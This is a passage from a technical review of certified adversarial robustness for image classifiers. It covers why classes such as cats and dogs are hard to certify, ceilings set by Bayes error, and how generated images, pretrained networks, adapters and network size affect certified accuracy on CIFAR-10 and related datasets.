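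Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity*, use this picture to explain why certified training does badly on similar classes. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a certified method at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network mislabelled 33.53% of dogs as cats but only 7.48% as cars.

In CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ balls of radius 8/255 around images of different classes do not overlap. Two such balls meet only if their centres are within 0.063 of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image.

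Wang and colleagues claim only that the verifier's estimates of what the network does inside the balls can overlap. Loose bounds overestimate how much the network's output varies inside each ball, and when two classes have similar scores, even a small overestimate can make their ranges overlap. Similar classes probably also differ in fewer of the large features that a robust network relies on, even if their photographs have very different backgrounds.

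The networks' mistakes fit this explanation. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that networks mistake cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, most errors were between classes in the same group. For example, the network often confused different classes of people with each other but almost never mistook them for reptiles.

Distance between classes only partly predicts robustness, however. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that robust accuracy tends to rise with this distance, but that it was lower on a smoothed version of MNIST than on other versions with the same distance.

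### Classes that vary more

Xu and colleagues propose that a class can also be harder because its examples are more spread out, even if no two classes are unusually close. They prove that, of two equally common Gaussian classes, the more spread-out one has the higher error, and that robust training widens the gap.

An example with a single input value shows the effect. A compact class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a varied class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier has one boundary, and the perturbation radius is 1. The table compares the boundary that minimises clean error with the one that minimises robust error.

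| Best boundary for | Position | Compact class, clean (%) | Varied class, clean (%) | Compact class, certified (%) | Varied class, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.34 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 74.9 |
| Robust accuracy | 0.24 | 98.7 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 64.8 |

The ordinary boundary gives the two classes almost the same certified accuracy. The robust boundary raises the average from 74.7% to 77.0%, gaining 15 points on the compact class but losing 10 on the varied one. As in the previous section's Gaussian example, more training data would not change these results.

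### Noise that erases a class

Randomized smoothing can also make some classes harder to certify. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region a smoothed classifier assigns to a class can shrink as the noise grows, especially if other classes surround it.

Suppose the original classifier labels every value between −0.5 and 0.5 "cat" and everything else "dog". With σ = 0.5, a cat at 0 keeps its label in 68% of the noisy copies and wins the vote. With σ = 1, it keeps its label in only 38% and loses. The smoothed classifier then never predicts "cat", although the original classifier labels this cat correctly.

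Training on noisy images reduces the accuracy lost through smoothing but does not always prevent it. Without such training, smoothing with σ = 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero for more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes. If a class performs poorly only at high noise levels, it makes sense to try a smaller σ or another certification method before collecting more images.

### A smaller radius between similar classes

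Wang and colleagues address this by requiring different radii for different pairs of classes. They group classes automatically by the similarity of the weights in a trained network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, the first split separates the six animals from the four vehicles. They train for a radius of 8/255 between these two groups and 2/255 between smaller groups inside them. When only two classes remain in a group, such as cars and trucks, they require no robustness between them.

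They tried this in a single network and in a decision tree, where a separate network makes each split. The table compares the best version of each with ordinary certified training at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified between animals and vehicles, 8/255 (%) | Certified within these groups, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius for all classes | 42.9 | 75.4 | 53.4 |
| Several radii, one network | 51.9 | 74.6 | 55.3 |
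| Several radii, decision tree | 63.2 | 79.7 | 59.7 |

Clean accuracy rose by 9 points in the single network and 20 in the tree. A tree that was robust only at the first split had even higher clean accuracy, at 73.8%.

This approach gives up the guarantee between similar classes. A certificate for the first split proves that no perturbation of up to 8/255 can change the prediction from animal to vehicle, but the same perturbation may still change it from cat to dog. For the final pairs, even the smallest perturbation may change the label. The 79.7% is not comparable with the ordinary certified accuracy of about 30% for the network with one radius, because a classifier that answered "animal" for every image would have a certified accuracy of 60% on the two-group question.

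This trade-off is reasonable if confusing similar classes does little harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes one speed-limit sign for another, which is usually less dangerous than mistaking it for a stop sign. But if the model must reliably distinguish the weak class from a similar class, the remedy removes the guarantee that was needed.

### Training for the weakest class

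Another approach keeps the radius and gives the weak class more influence on training, most simply by weighting its loss more heavily. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* increased the weight on the cat class a hundredfold in ordinary training. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. In adversarial training, a gentler scheme that adjusted all the class weights after each pass raised accuracy under attack by about 7 points on cats but lowered it from 48.8% to 40.2% overall.

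Jin and colleagues chose the weights based on the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, which records what share of each class the classifier mistakes for each other class. If it labels 25% of cats "dog" and 10% "deer", and makes no other errors on cats, the cat column adds up to 35%, the error rate for cats. The largest column sum is the worst-class error.

They prove an upper limit on this error for new images. It has two parts:

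- The first part is the principal eigenvalue of the confusion matrix on the training images, multiplied by a constant. Training can reduce this eigenvalue directly.
- The second part depends on the network's weights and on the number of training images in the smallest class. It shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as many images would halve it.

The limit concerns misclassification of unperturbed images, so it does not directly bound certified accuracy. It should also use the largest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector, instead of an eigenvalue. If a classifier labels every cat "dog" and every dog correctly, both eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 confusion matrix are zero, although the worst-class error is 100%. The largest singular value in this example is 1. Jin and colleagues' algorithm does use the singular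 value. It calculates how strongly each type of confusion affects that value, then adds a matching penalty to the training loss.

They fine-tuned existing CIFAR-10 networks for ten passes. For the network mentioned above, certified accuracy in the weakest class rose from 32% to 42% at a radius of 0.25, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. Four earlier methods for reducing class gaps reached 32% to 36% in the weakest class. Across nine combinations of noise and radius for Cohen and colleagues' networks, the weakest class gained 2 to 10 points, and overall certified accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points.

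The individual gains are uncertain because each class had only 50 test images. The rise from 32% to 42% is a net gain of five images, and chance alone would produce a change that large at least 6% of the time. The nine results all point in the same direction, but they are not independent because they share test images. If the gain is real, the training objective accounted for about a third of the 28-point gap between the weakest class and the average, since the method added no images.

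### A ceiling from overlapping classes

All these remedies can help only if a better classifier exists. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution. If two classes overlap, so that some images could belong to either, the Bayes error is above zero and no training method can remove it.

Requiring robustness lowers the highest achievable accuracy further. In the previous section's example of two equally common Gaussian classes, even the best classifier classified 97.7% of inputs correctly but certified only 84.1%.

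Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate this ceiling for real datasets. They spread out each class's distribution by mixing every point with its ε-ball, then found the boundary where the most likely class changes. Points within ε of that boundary count as failures, as do points further away that don't belong to the most likely class. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they calculated a ceiling of 67.49%, compared with the best published certified accuracy in 2023 of 62.84%.

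They also tested the idea on Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents whose distributions are known. The calculated ceiling was 85.72%. As the test set grew, the certified accuracy of a network with certified training settled at 84.24%. The network stayed the same, and the larger test set only measured its accuracy more precisely. The experiment therefore shows that the network was close to the calculated ceiling, but not that adding training images stops helping.

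The CIFAR-10 figure may be unreliable. The true distribution of images in each class is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small bump of probability around every image and adding up the bumps. The images are far apart in a space with 3,072 dimensions, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

The formula itself also sets the ceiling too low, because it counts failures over the spread-out distribution, whereas certified accuracy counts them over the original images. For the two Gaussian classes, it gives a ceiling of 80.5%, yet a simple decision boundary at zero achieves 84.1% certified accuracy. Using the original distribution in the last step raises the ceiling to exactly 84.1%.

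Recent networks have nearly reached the CIFAR-10 figure of 67.49%. Kaulen's standard-width network from the 2026 verification competition has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at the same radius. If at least 22% of the images on which verification timed out are robust, the network is robust on more than 67.49% of the test set.

### The objection from human vision

Prach and Lampert argue that people recognise photographs accurately even after small perturbations. If so, a person is a classifier whose robust accuracy is close to their clean accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 67.49% ceiling, which is supposed to apply to every possible classifier.

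Zhang and Sun reply that real images are ambiguous because photography and compression lose information. They point to CIFAR-10H, a relabelling project in which human annotators disagreed on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they labelled. But a classifier can still be certified on an image that annotators disagree about. If 49 of 50 people call an image a cat and the dataset labels it "cat", a classifier that answers "cat" throughout the ε-ball still counts as correct.

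Their own estimate that the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 is at most 5.2% supports the same point. Ambiguity in the original images therefore explains at most about 5 of the 32.5 points between the ceiling and 100%. The other 27 points depend on the claim that many images lie within 2/255 of an unavoidable boundary. The relabelling does not test that claim, so it leaves the objection largely unanswered.

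Yang and colleagues' distances are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem. They prove that some classifier, such as the nearest-neighbour rule applied to the whole dataset, is both accurate and robust on all the measured images, but not that the underlying classes are separate. If someone labelled photographs from a single class "A" or "B" by coin flip, the nearest A and B would still be far apart, although no classifier could predict the labels of new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect robustness on the full distribution.

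They also found that robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed some of these gaps. This suggests that poor generalisation accounts for much of the shortfall. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise describes estimates of the lowest possible adversarial risk on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that are lower than the risk the best defences achieve. Robustness on CIFAR-10 probably has a ceiling, since some of the images are ambiguous, but there is no reliable estimate of it, either overall or for individual classes.

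### When a weak class suggests missing data

A class that ranks last in certified robustness on a balanced dataset may resemble another class, vary more than the other classes or be harder to certify because of the training objective. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence that it has too few images. However, a class can have too few images even when every class has the same number. If cats vary more than cars in pose, shape and background, 5,000 images cover less of the variation among cats, so cats may need more images to reach the same coverage.

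Certified accuracy on a class's training images helps indicate whether the class would benefit from more images. Suppose a network's certified accuracy is 90% on training cats but only 40% on test cats. Its robustness transfers poorly to new cats, so more varied cat images could help. If certified accuracy is only 45% on the training cats, the network has yet to fit its existing images robustly, and adding more is unlikely to fix that.

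The network's confusions can also suggest which images to add. If nearly all the cat images that fail certification have adversarial examples that the network labels "dog", images of cats that look like dogs, and of dogs that look like cats, are probably more useful than random new cat images. It is best to compare the class's certified accuracy after the addition with its own accuracy before, because cats may remain below cars even when they have all the data they need.

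## Data augmentation, generated images and pretraining as substitutes for real examples

Some classes are hard to photograph, and others need an expert to label them. Several techniques can stand in for new labelled images, but they differ in how much information they add. Crops, flips and noise only alter existing training images. A generative model produces new images, but it learns what a class looks like from existing ones. Unlabelled images and pretrained networks can bring in information from outside the training set.

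### Crops, flips and noise

A mirrored photograph of a cat usually differs from the original by far more than the standard test radii, so a certificate for one does not cover the other. Training on both lets the network widen its margin around two separate points. Shifting the picture by a few pixels has the same effect. But the copies show the same animal in the same pose and light, so they add less variety than new photographs would.

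In the scaling experiments on CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert used this kind of augmentation at every training-set size, with random crops, random flips and blanked-out patches. Each doubling of the number of photographs still added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

The effect of added noise depends on the certification method:

- In a 1-Lipschitz network, if a photograph has a margin of 0.30, every copy with noise of ℓ2 length 0.1 has a margin of at least 0.158. Training on such copies adds little to a loss that already rewards wide margins.
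- Certified training with bound propagation already covers every noisy copy inside the ε-ball, so noise smaller than ε is redundant. Crops and flips can still help because they fall outside the ball.
- Randomized smoothing needs noise in training. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, roughly a hundred times the 36/255 test radius, and an ordinary network has never seen such images. The noise prepares the network for the vote but adds no information about what cats look like.

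In *DE-CROP*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) measured the effect of ordinary augmentation on a very small training set. They used smoothing with a fixed, pretrained classifier and added a network, called a denoiser, that removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. They trained the denoiser on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. Light, medium and heavy augmentation apply increasingly strong geometric changes. Mixup blends two images, and cutmix pastes part of one image into another.

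| Augmentation | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier (%) | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 7.8 |
| Light | 29.8 | 9.2 |
| Medium | 26.4 | 7.4 |
| Heavy | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 24.2 | 5.4 |
| Cutmix | 19.8 | 3.2 |

All the figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images. If so, the 1.4-point gain in certified accuracy from light augmentation amounts to seven images and could be chance. The losses from heavy augmentation and cutmix are less likely to be chance. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the fixed classifier mislabels strongly altered images and so gives the denoiser misleading feedback. A classifier trained on altered images might not have this problem, so the table is not evidence against heavy augmentation in general.

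### Images from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from real images how to turn random noise into a new image by removing the noise in small steps. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, tested whether such images can raise certified accuracy. They used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it was trained on no real images beyond those available to the classifiers.

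They generated pools of 50,000 to 10 million images. Each training epoch used 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, whatever the pool size, so a larger pool added variety without adding training steps. They trained four network designs that limit how fast the output can change: LOT and GloroNet for the ℓ2 norm, and SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net for the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives certified accuracy for five of their configurations, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 or an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

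| Network | No generated images (%) | 1 million (%) | 5 million (%) | 10 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large (ℓ2) | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet, large (ℓ2) | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |
| SortNet with dropout (ℓ∞) | 39.72 | 41.23 | 40.35 | 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout (ℓ∞) | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| ℓ∞-dist Net (ℓ∞) | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |

The best ℓ2 result was 69.05%, 3.95 points above the previous best on a public leaderboard. The best ℓ∞ result was 41.78%, 1.39 points above the previous best there. (The paper's introduction swaps these two gains.) Compared with the best networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained without generated images, the gains were 3.84 points for ℓ2 and 2.06 points for ℓ∞. They note that another group had reached 70.1% in the ℓ2 setting, also with generated images.

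They trained each configuration only once, and estimate that a different seed or a small change in settings can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The overall gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, because adding 1 million generated images raised certified accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 points in all 27 combinations of design, size and training length that they tried on CIFAR-10.

The images helped the two best networks in different ways. The large LOT network gained certified accuracy because it misclassified fewer images. Its clean accuracy rose by 4.8 points and its certified accuracy by 4.7, so the share of images that it classified correctly but could not certify stayed at about 12%. SortNet without dropout gained certified accuracy because its certified radii grew. Its clean accuracy stayed at about 55%, while the share of images that it classified correctly but could not certify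 fell from 18% to 13%.

Altstidl and colleagues compared their best LOT networks trained with and without generated images. With generated images, 698 of the 10,000 test images gained a certificate and 246 lost one. They did not break these numbers down by class, so some classes may have gained nothing or got worse.

### The plateau at 1 million images

Increasing the pool from 1 million to 10 million images had almost no effect. Over the 21 ℓ2 combinations, certified accuracy rose by an average of 0.1 points, and no combination gained more than 0.4. The paper describes this as a plateau. An earlier version, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), concluded from the same figures that 1 million images was "not optimal in most scenarios", but the differences are smaller than the effect of a new seed, so "plateau" is the better description. ℓ∞-dist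 Net did worse with 10 million images than with 1 million. This contradicts the October 2026 survey by Brau and colleagues, which cites the study as showing that certified accuracy rises monotonically with the number of generated images.

Altstidl and colleagues relate the size of the gain from generated images to the generalization gap, which is clean accuracy on the training images minus clean accuracy on the test images. A large gap means the network has overfitted its training images. They compared SortNet with and without dropout, which limits overfitting. After 3,000 passes on real images alone, the gap was 4.2 points with dropout and 12.9 without. Generated images then added 1.6 points of certified accuracy with dropout and 4.3 without, leaving the network without dropout slightly ahead.

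With enough generated images, every design did almost as well on new images as on its training images. This could explain the plateau, since more images of the same kind would then do little to improve the network.

Training for longer becomes more useful when generated images are added. On real images alone, tripling the number of passes raised the small LOT network's certified accuracy by 0.4 points, from 63.45% to 63.81%. With 10 million generated images, the same change raised it by 1.9 points, from 66.17% to 68.07%.

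The generated images helped much less than the same number of photographs would have. Adding one million of them improved the large LOT network by 4.5 points, slightly less than Prach and Lampert's networks gained from one doubling of real data. By that measure, a million generated images helped about as much as another 50,000 photographs would have, or about 20 generated images per photograph, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

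### Reconciling the plateau with continued scaling

Prach and Lampert also trained on generated images and reported that their scaling trend extends to them. Their pool contained only 1 million images, and both studies found gains up to about that size. Only Altstidl and colleagues tested larger pools, so the trend need not conflict with the plateau. Even in the range up to 1 million images, Prach and Lampert's gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size.

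The experiments also differ in the amount of training. Prach and Lampert made 3,000 passes at every training-set size, so a network trained on 1 million images processed 3 billion in total, counting repeats. The large LOT network processed 30 million in its longest run, of which 21 million were generated. It therefore processed each generated image about 21 times with a pool of 1 million, and about twice with a pool of 10 million. If 21 repetitions are too few for the network to start memorising individual images, replacing the repeats with new images changes little. A larger network or a much longer run might gain all it can from the pool of 1 million and benefit from a larger one.

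Altstidl and colleagues concluded that the plateau does not depend on network size, but their networks were fairly small, and no run combined a much larger network with much longer training. Comparing 1 million and 10 million images while increasing both network size and training length would settle the question.

Prach and Lampert suggest that the gains shrink partly because generated images are of lower quality. Their 1 million images probably came from a set whose creators had kept only the fifth of the images that a classifier labelled most confidently. Altstidl and colleagues drew their images at random to avoid this selection.

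The benefit of more data could also depend on the certification method, so a plateau in 1-Lipschitz networks does not mean that other methods stop improving at the same point. Prach and Lampert's estimate for randomized smoothing kept rising up to 1 million images. Altstidl and colleagues did not test smoothing, but they cite earlier work on adversarial training in which going from 1 million to 100 million generated images raised empirical robustness by about 2.5 points. Brau and colleagues report that the best empirical result on CIFAR-10, 74%, came from training on 300 million generated images.

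### When generated images make certified training fail

In an appendix, Altstidl and colleagues report much worse results from using generated images with MTL-IBP, a certified training method that combines interval bound propagation with adversarial training. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Generated images | 260 passes: clean (%) | 260 passes: certified (%) | 520 passes: clean (%) | 520 passes: certified (%) |
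|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 35.1 | 54.7 | 36.0 |
| 100,000 | 57.7 | 32.0 | 55.9 | 34.6 |
| 200,000 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 57.3 | 33.1 |
| 500,000 | 79.3 | 0.3 | 68.6 | 17.6 |
| 5 million | 94.6 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 |

Several of these verification runs did not finish within 24 hours, so some figures cover only part of the test set, but the direction is still clear. With 5 million generated images, the networks classified images accurately but had no certified robustness. A simple attack quickly found adversarial examples, so loose bounds were not the reason.

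Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated images. The table suggests, though nobody has confirmed it, that the problem was a training schedule that did not suit the size of the pool, not the images themselves. Clean accuracy was almost 95%, as ordinary training would produce, so the robust part of the objective seems to have stopped working. Doubling the number of passes from 260 to 520 also delayed the collapse, raising certified accuracy with 200,000 generated images from 21% to 33%.

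Anyone who adds generated images to this kind of training should first check certified accuracy at a small scale. Clean accuracy would be misleading, since it rose by 40 points while certified accuracy fell to zero.

### Whether generated images help because they are easy

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) obtained larger gains from generated images with a bigger Lipschitz network. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and varied the mix of real and generated images in each batch. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

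| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

The best mixture of real and generated images added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Generated images alone also outperformed real images alone. Altstidl and colleagues found the same for the two designs on which they made this comparison. This may be partly because the network trains on far more distinct images.

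Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest instead that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. They argue that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity and use much of it to fit hard photographs, such as outliers and images close to the decision boundary. Adding easy images reduces the share of hard ones, leaving more capacity for learning a robust boundary for typical images. Their evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. A more direct test would be to remove the hard photographs without adding any images and measure how much of the gain remains.

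If generated images help by adding variety, they could improve coverage of unusual examples in a weak class such as cats. If they help by being easy, they may improve certified accuracy on typical cats but leave it unchanged or lower on unusual ones. Measuring certified accuracy separately on common and rare kinds of cat would help distinguish the two explanations.

The 78.1% result also relied on information from outside CIFAR-10. Hu, Leino and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images to discard the fifth of the generated images that seemed least likely to match their labels. However, this filter accounts for little of the gain, adding 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100 when training used equal numbers of real and generated images.

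### Generating images of a class with few examples

A diffusion model can generate any number of cat images, but all its cat-specific information comes from the cats in its training set. If none of them was photographed from behind, the model has no direct information about that view. It might still combine features of cats with features of dogs seen from behind, since one model generates all the classes. This could add some real variety, but it could also produce images labeled "cat" that look more like dogs.

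Generated images helped at least as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 photographs, a tenth as many. With the standard number of training passes, Altstidl and colleagues' large LOT network gained 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 on CIFAR-10, and their large GloroNet gained 2.5 and 2.0. This is mildly encouraging for small classes, but the diffusion model still learned from 50,000 photographs in total and no class was rarer than the others, which is an easier case than a single class with 50 examples.

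Incorrect labels may be a greater problem for small classes. Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute the filter's larger effect on CIFAR-100 to a higher proportion of mislabelled generated images. Filtering can also remove useful images, because a classifier that has seen few cats may be least confident about unusual ones and discard images that would add coverage. Nayak and colleagues avoided generative models, arguing that such models are hard to train and perform poorly with limited data, but they did not test this.

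The removal experiment described earlier, which cuts the cat class from 4,500 images to 450, could test whether generated images can replace real ones, but only if the diffusion model is also trained on the reduced set. Ready-made collections of generated CIFAR-10 images come from models trained on all 5,000 cat images in the training set, so using them would bring back information from the deleted images and make generated images look like a better substitute than they are.

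Adding generated cat images also increases the class's share of the training loss, so the fair comparison is with the version of that experiment that reweights the 450 real cat images. If the generated images do no better than reweighting, they have corrected the class imbalance without adding coverage.

A quicker check is to measure the distance from each held-out real cat image to the nearest cat image in the training set, before and after adding the generated ones. If Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 effective dimensions holds for cats, going from 450 to 4,500 real images would shorten the typical distance by about 8%. If the generated images shorten it by only 1%, they are probably close copies of the originals. Pixel distance is a crude measure of variety, so this check can help decide whether to run the full experiment but can't replace it.

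### Unlabelled images

Sometimes a class has few labelled images only because labelling is expensive. A traffic camera may record thousands of vehicles of a rare type that nobody has labelled. Pseudo-labelling uses a network trained on the labelled images to predict labels for the others, then trains a robust network on both sets. Unlike generated images, the added images are real photographs, so they can show poses and backgrounds that the labelled set lacks.

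Carmon and colleagues found in 2019 that adding pseudo-labelled data to the training set substantially improves empirical robustness, and they also reported gains in certified accuracy with randomized smoothing. Zhai and colleagues measured only empirical robustness. The main limitation, as Nayak and colleagues point out, is that the pseudo-labels get worse as the amount of labelled data falls.

This is a serious problem for a weak class. Suppose 1,000 of the unlabelled images show cats, and the labelling network recognises only 60% of them. The robust network then trains on 400 mislabelled cats, most of them labelled as dogs if the labelling network usually confuses the two. These 400 are likely to include the unusual cats that the training set most needs, and their wrong labels push the decision boundary in the wrong direction. A person could check the images that the labelling network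 labels "cat" or "dog" with low confidence, which would take much less work than labelling the whole collection.

### Pretrained networks

Pretraining means training a network on a large dataset and then adapting it to the task at hand. DE-CROP shows that a pretrained classifier can reduce the number of images needed for certification. When only 500 CIFAR-10 images were used, ordinary smoothing with a classifier trained from scratch did no better than chance. A pretrained classifier combined with a denoiser trained on the same 500 images reached a certified accuracy of 9.2% at a radius of 0.25, and the DE-CROP method raised this to 27.2%.

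The method creates two extra training images from each original. For the first, an attack changes the original slightly until the classifier gives it a different label, which produces an image near the decision boundary. For the second, the method adjusts another copy until its class scores lie between those of the original and the boundary image. The denoiser learns to clean noisy versions of all three images so that the classifier responds to them as it does to the clean originals.

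Boundary images alone did not improve on the 9.2%, but adding the intermediate images raised certified accuracy to 22.0%. Matching the overall distribution of the classifier's internal features on clean and denoised images added the remaining 5 points. A denoiser trained on the full dataset does much better. Hu, Leino and colleagues list 56% at the same radius for an earlier denoising method.

However, the pretrained classifier had already learned from all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. DE-CROP used the 500 images only to train the denoiser to remove noise. It is therefore useful when someone has a good classifier but little access to its training data. It does not show that 50 images per class are enough when no larger dataset exists.

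Other methods also add small trainable parts to a pretrained network. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) adds a module and a new final layer, and reports that this can make uncertified classifiers certifiable and improve certified ones. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* adapts models trained on medical images and text, using either a few labelled examples or only the test images, and reports significantly higher certified accuracy than existing methods.

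Adapting a 1-Lipschitz network takes more care because ordinary fine-tuning can invalidate its guarantee. If fine-tuning doubles the Lipschitz limit and leaves the margin unchanged, every certified radius halves. The limit stays the same if fine-tuning trains only newly inserted orthogonal matrices, which are the rotations and reflections that 1-Lipschitz designs typically use.

The company EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste used this idea to diagnose hair loss from close-up images of the scalp. They started with a certified network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and adapted it with images from 143 patients. The company's announcement, published by Business News This Week in December 2026, gives these results:

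| Method of adaptation | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapters | 80.4 | 63.8 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 82.5 | 35.6 | 0 |
| LoRA (small additions to the weights) | 71.5 | 31.6 | 0 |

Fine-tuning all the weights gave slightly higher clean accuracy but far fewer certified images, as expected from the argument about the Lipschitz limit. The adapters also have only about 100,000 trainable parameters in total, which should reduce overfitting on a small dataset.

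The comparison shows the value of preserving the Lipschitz limit, but it does not measure how many medical images the pretraining replaced. That would require a certified network trained from scratch on the same patients, which the announcement does not report. The announcement also lists patient-level validation as a future step, so the training and test sets may contain images of the same people. If they do, certified accuracy on new patients could be considerably lower.

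Pretraining also makes it harder to test the effect of missing data. ImageNet contains many cats, so a network pretrained on it may keep much of its certified accuracy on cats after most of them are deleted from the CIFAR-10 training set. That would show that the pretrained network needs few additional cat images, but it would provide little evidence about subjects absent from the pretraining images, such as a scalp disease or a rare type of vehicle.

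## How much a larger network helps

A larger network may learn more from the same training images, though it adds no new information about a class. Its capacity, the range of functions it can fit, depends mainly on its depth (the number of layers), its width (the number of values each layer computes) and its parameter count. Extra capacity can raise certified accuracy if the current network is too small for its training set, but it can also make robustness harder to certify.

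### Testing whether capacity is the limit

A network that is too small to be robust should fail even on its own training images. But the 1-Lipschitz network from the first section, a multilayer perceptron that Prach and Lampert trained without data augmentation, was certifiably robust on almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images. A convolutional network trained in the same way also fitted the training images robustly. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius.

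With augmentation, the convolutional network certified 93% of the training images and 62% of the test images at 36/255. Failure to fit the training images therefore accounts for 7 of the 38 percentage points missing on the test set, and the drop from training to test images accounts for the other 31.

Prach and Lampert call this robust overfitting. Other papers use the term for a drop in robustness on test images as training continues. Altstidl and colleagues found almost no such drop in their Lipschitz networks, where certified accuracy at the end of training was within half a percentage point of its peak.

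The special layers of 1-Lipschitz networks do not seem to be the obstacle either. Prach and Lampert trained one design with a loss that divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, only the relative sizes of the scores matter, so widening the margins by scaling up the scores does not reduce the loss. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and zero certified accuracy. With t = 0.1, the same design reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The design can generalise well or certify many images, but no value of t they tried achieved both.

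They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but expect larger networks to help if the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude. Even at the current training-set size, a network that fits its training images may still generalise less well than a larger one that fits the same images, and the test does not rule this out. Measuring that benefit requires directly comparing networks of different sizes.

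### Network size and generated images together

Altstidl and colleagues trained several sizes of GloroNet with and without images from a diffusion model. The smallest has 6 layers of width 128 and the largest has 18 layers of width 256. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 after 2,400 passes.

| Network | No generated images (%) | With generated images (%) | Gain from images (points) |
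|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 64.14 | 66.60 | 2.46 |
| Largest | 65.21 | 68.12 | 2.91 |
| Gain from size (points) | 1.07 | 1.52 | |

Enlarging the network alone added 1.07 points, adding images alone added 2.46, and doing both added 3.98. The joint gain is 0.45 points more than the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence that size and data reinforce each other, because each figure comes from a single run and changing the random seed alone could produce a difference that small.

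The other runs gave mixed results. For GloroNet after 800 and 1,600 passes, the joint gain was almost 0.2 points less than the sum of the separate gains. For LOT, comparing 10 layers with 40, it was 0.25 to 0.40 points more than the sum at all three training lengths. Averaged over the six comparisons, the joint gain was 0.2 points more than the sum, so the two gains are roughly additive at these sizes.

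The separate gains from network size and generated images are more consistent. The largest network beat the smallest by 0.6 to 1.7 points in all 12 comparisons, with and without generated images. Generated images added 2.0 to 4.7 points, more than the larger network did, even though the largest GloroNet has about 12 times as many weights in its main layers as the smallest. The larger network also needed more computation for every training step, whereas the images added no training steps.

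### Scaling to billions of parameters

These networks are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks stayed small because keeping their weight matrices orthogonal took too much computation. LipNeXt updates each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal, and replaces convolutions with a shift of some values to neighbouring positions. These changes let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

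In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This increased the number of parameters sixteenfold, so each doubling added about 1.8 points on average, and the gains did not flatten. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6 points.

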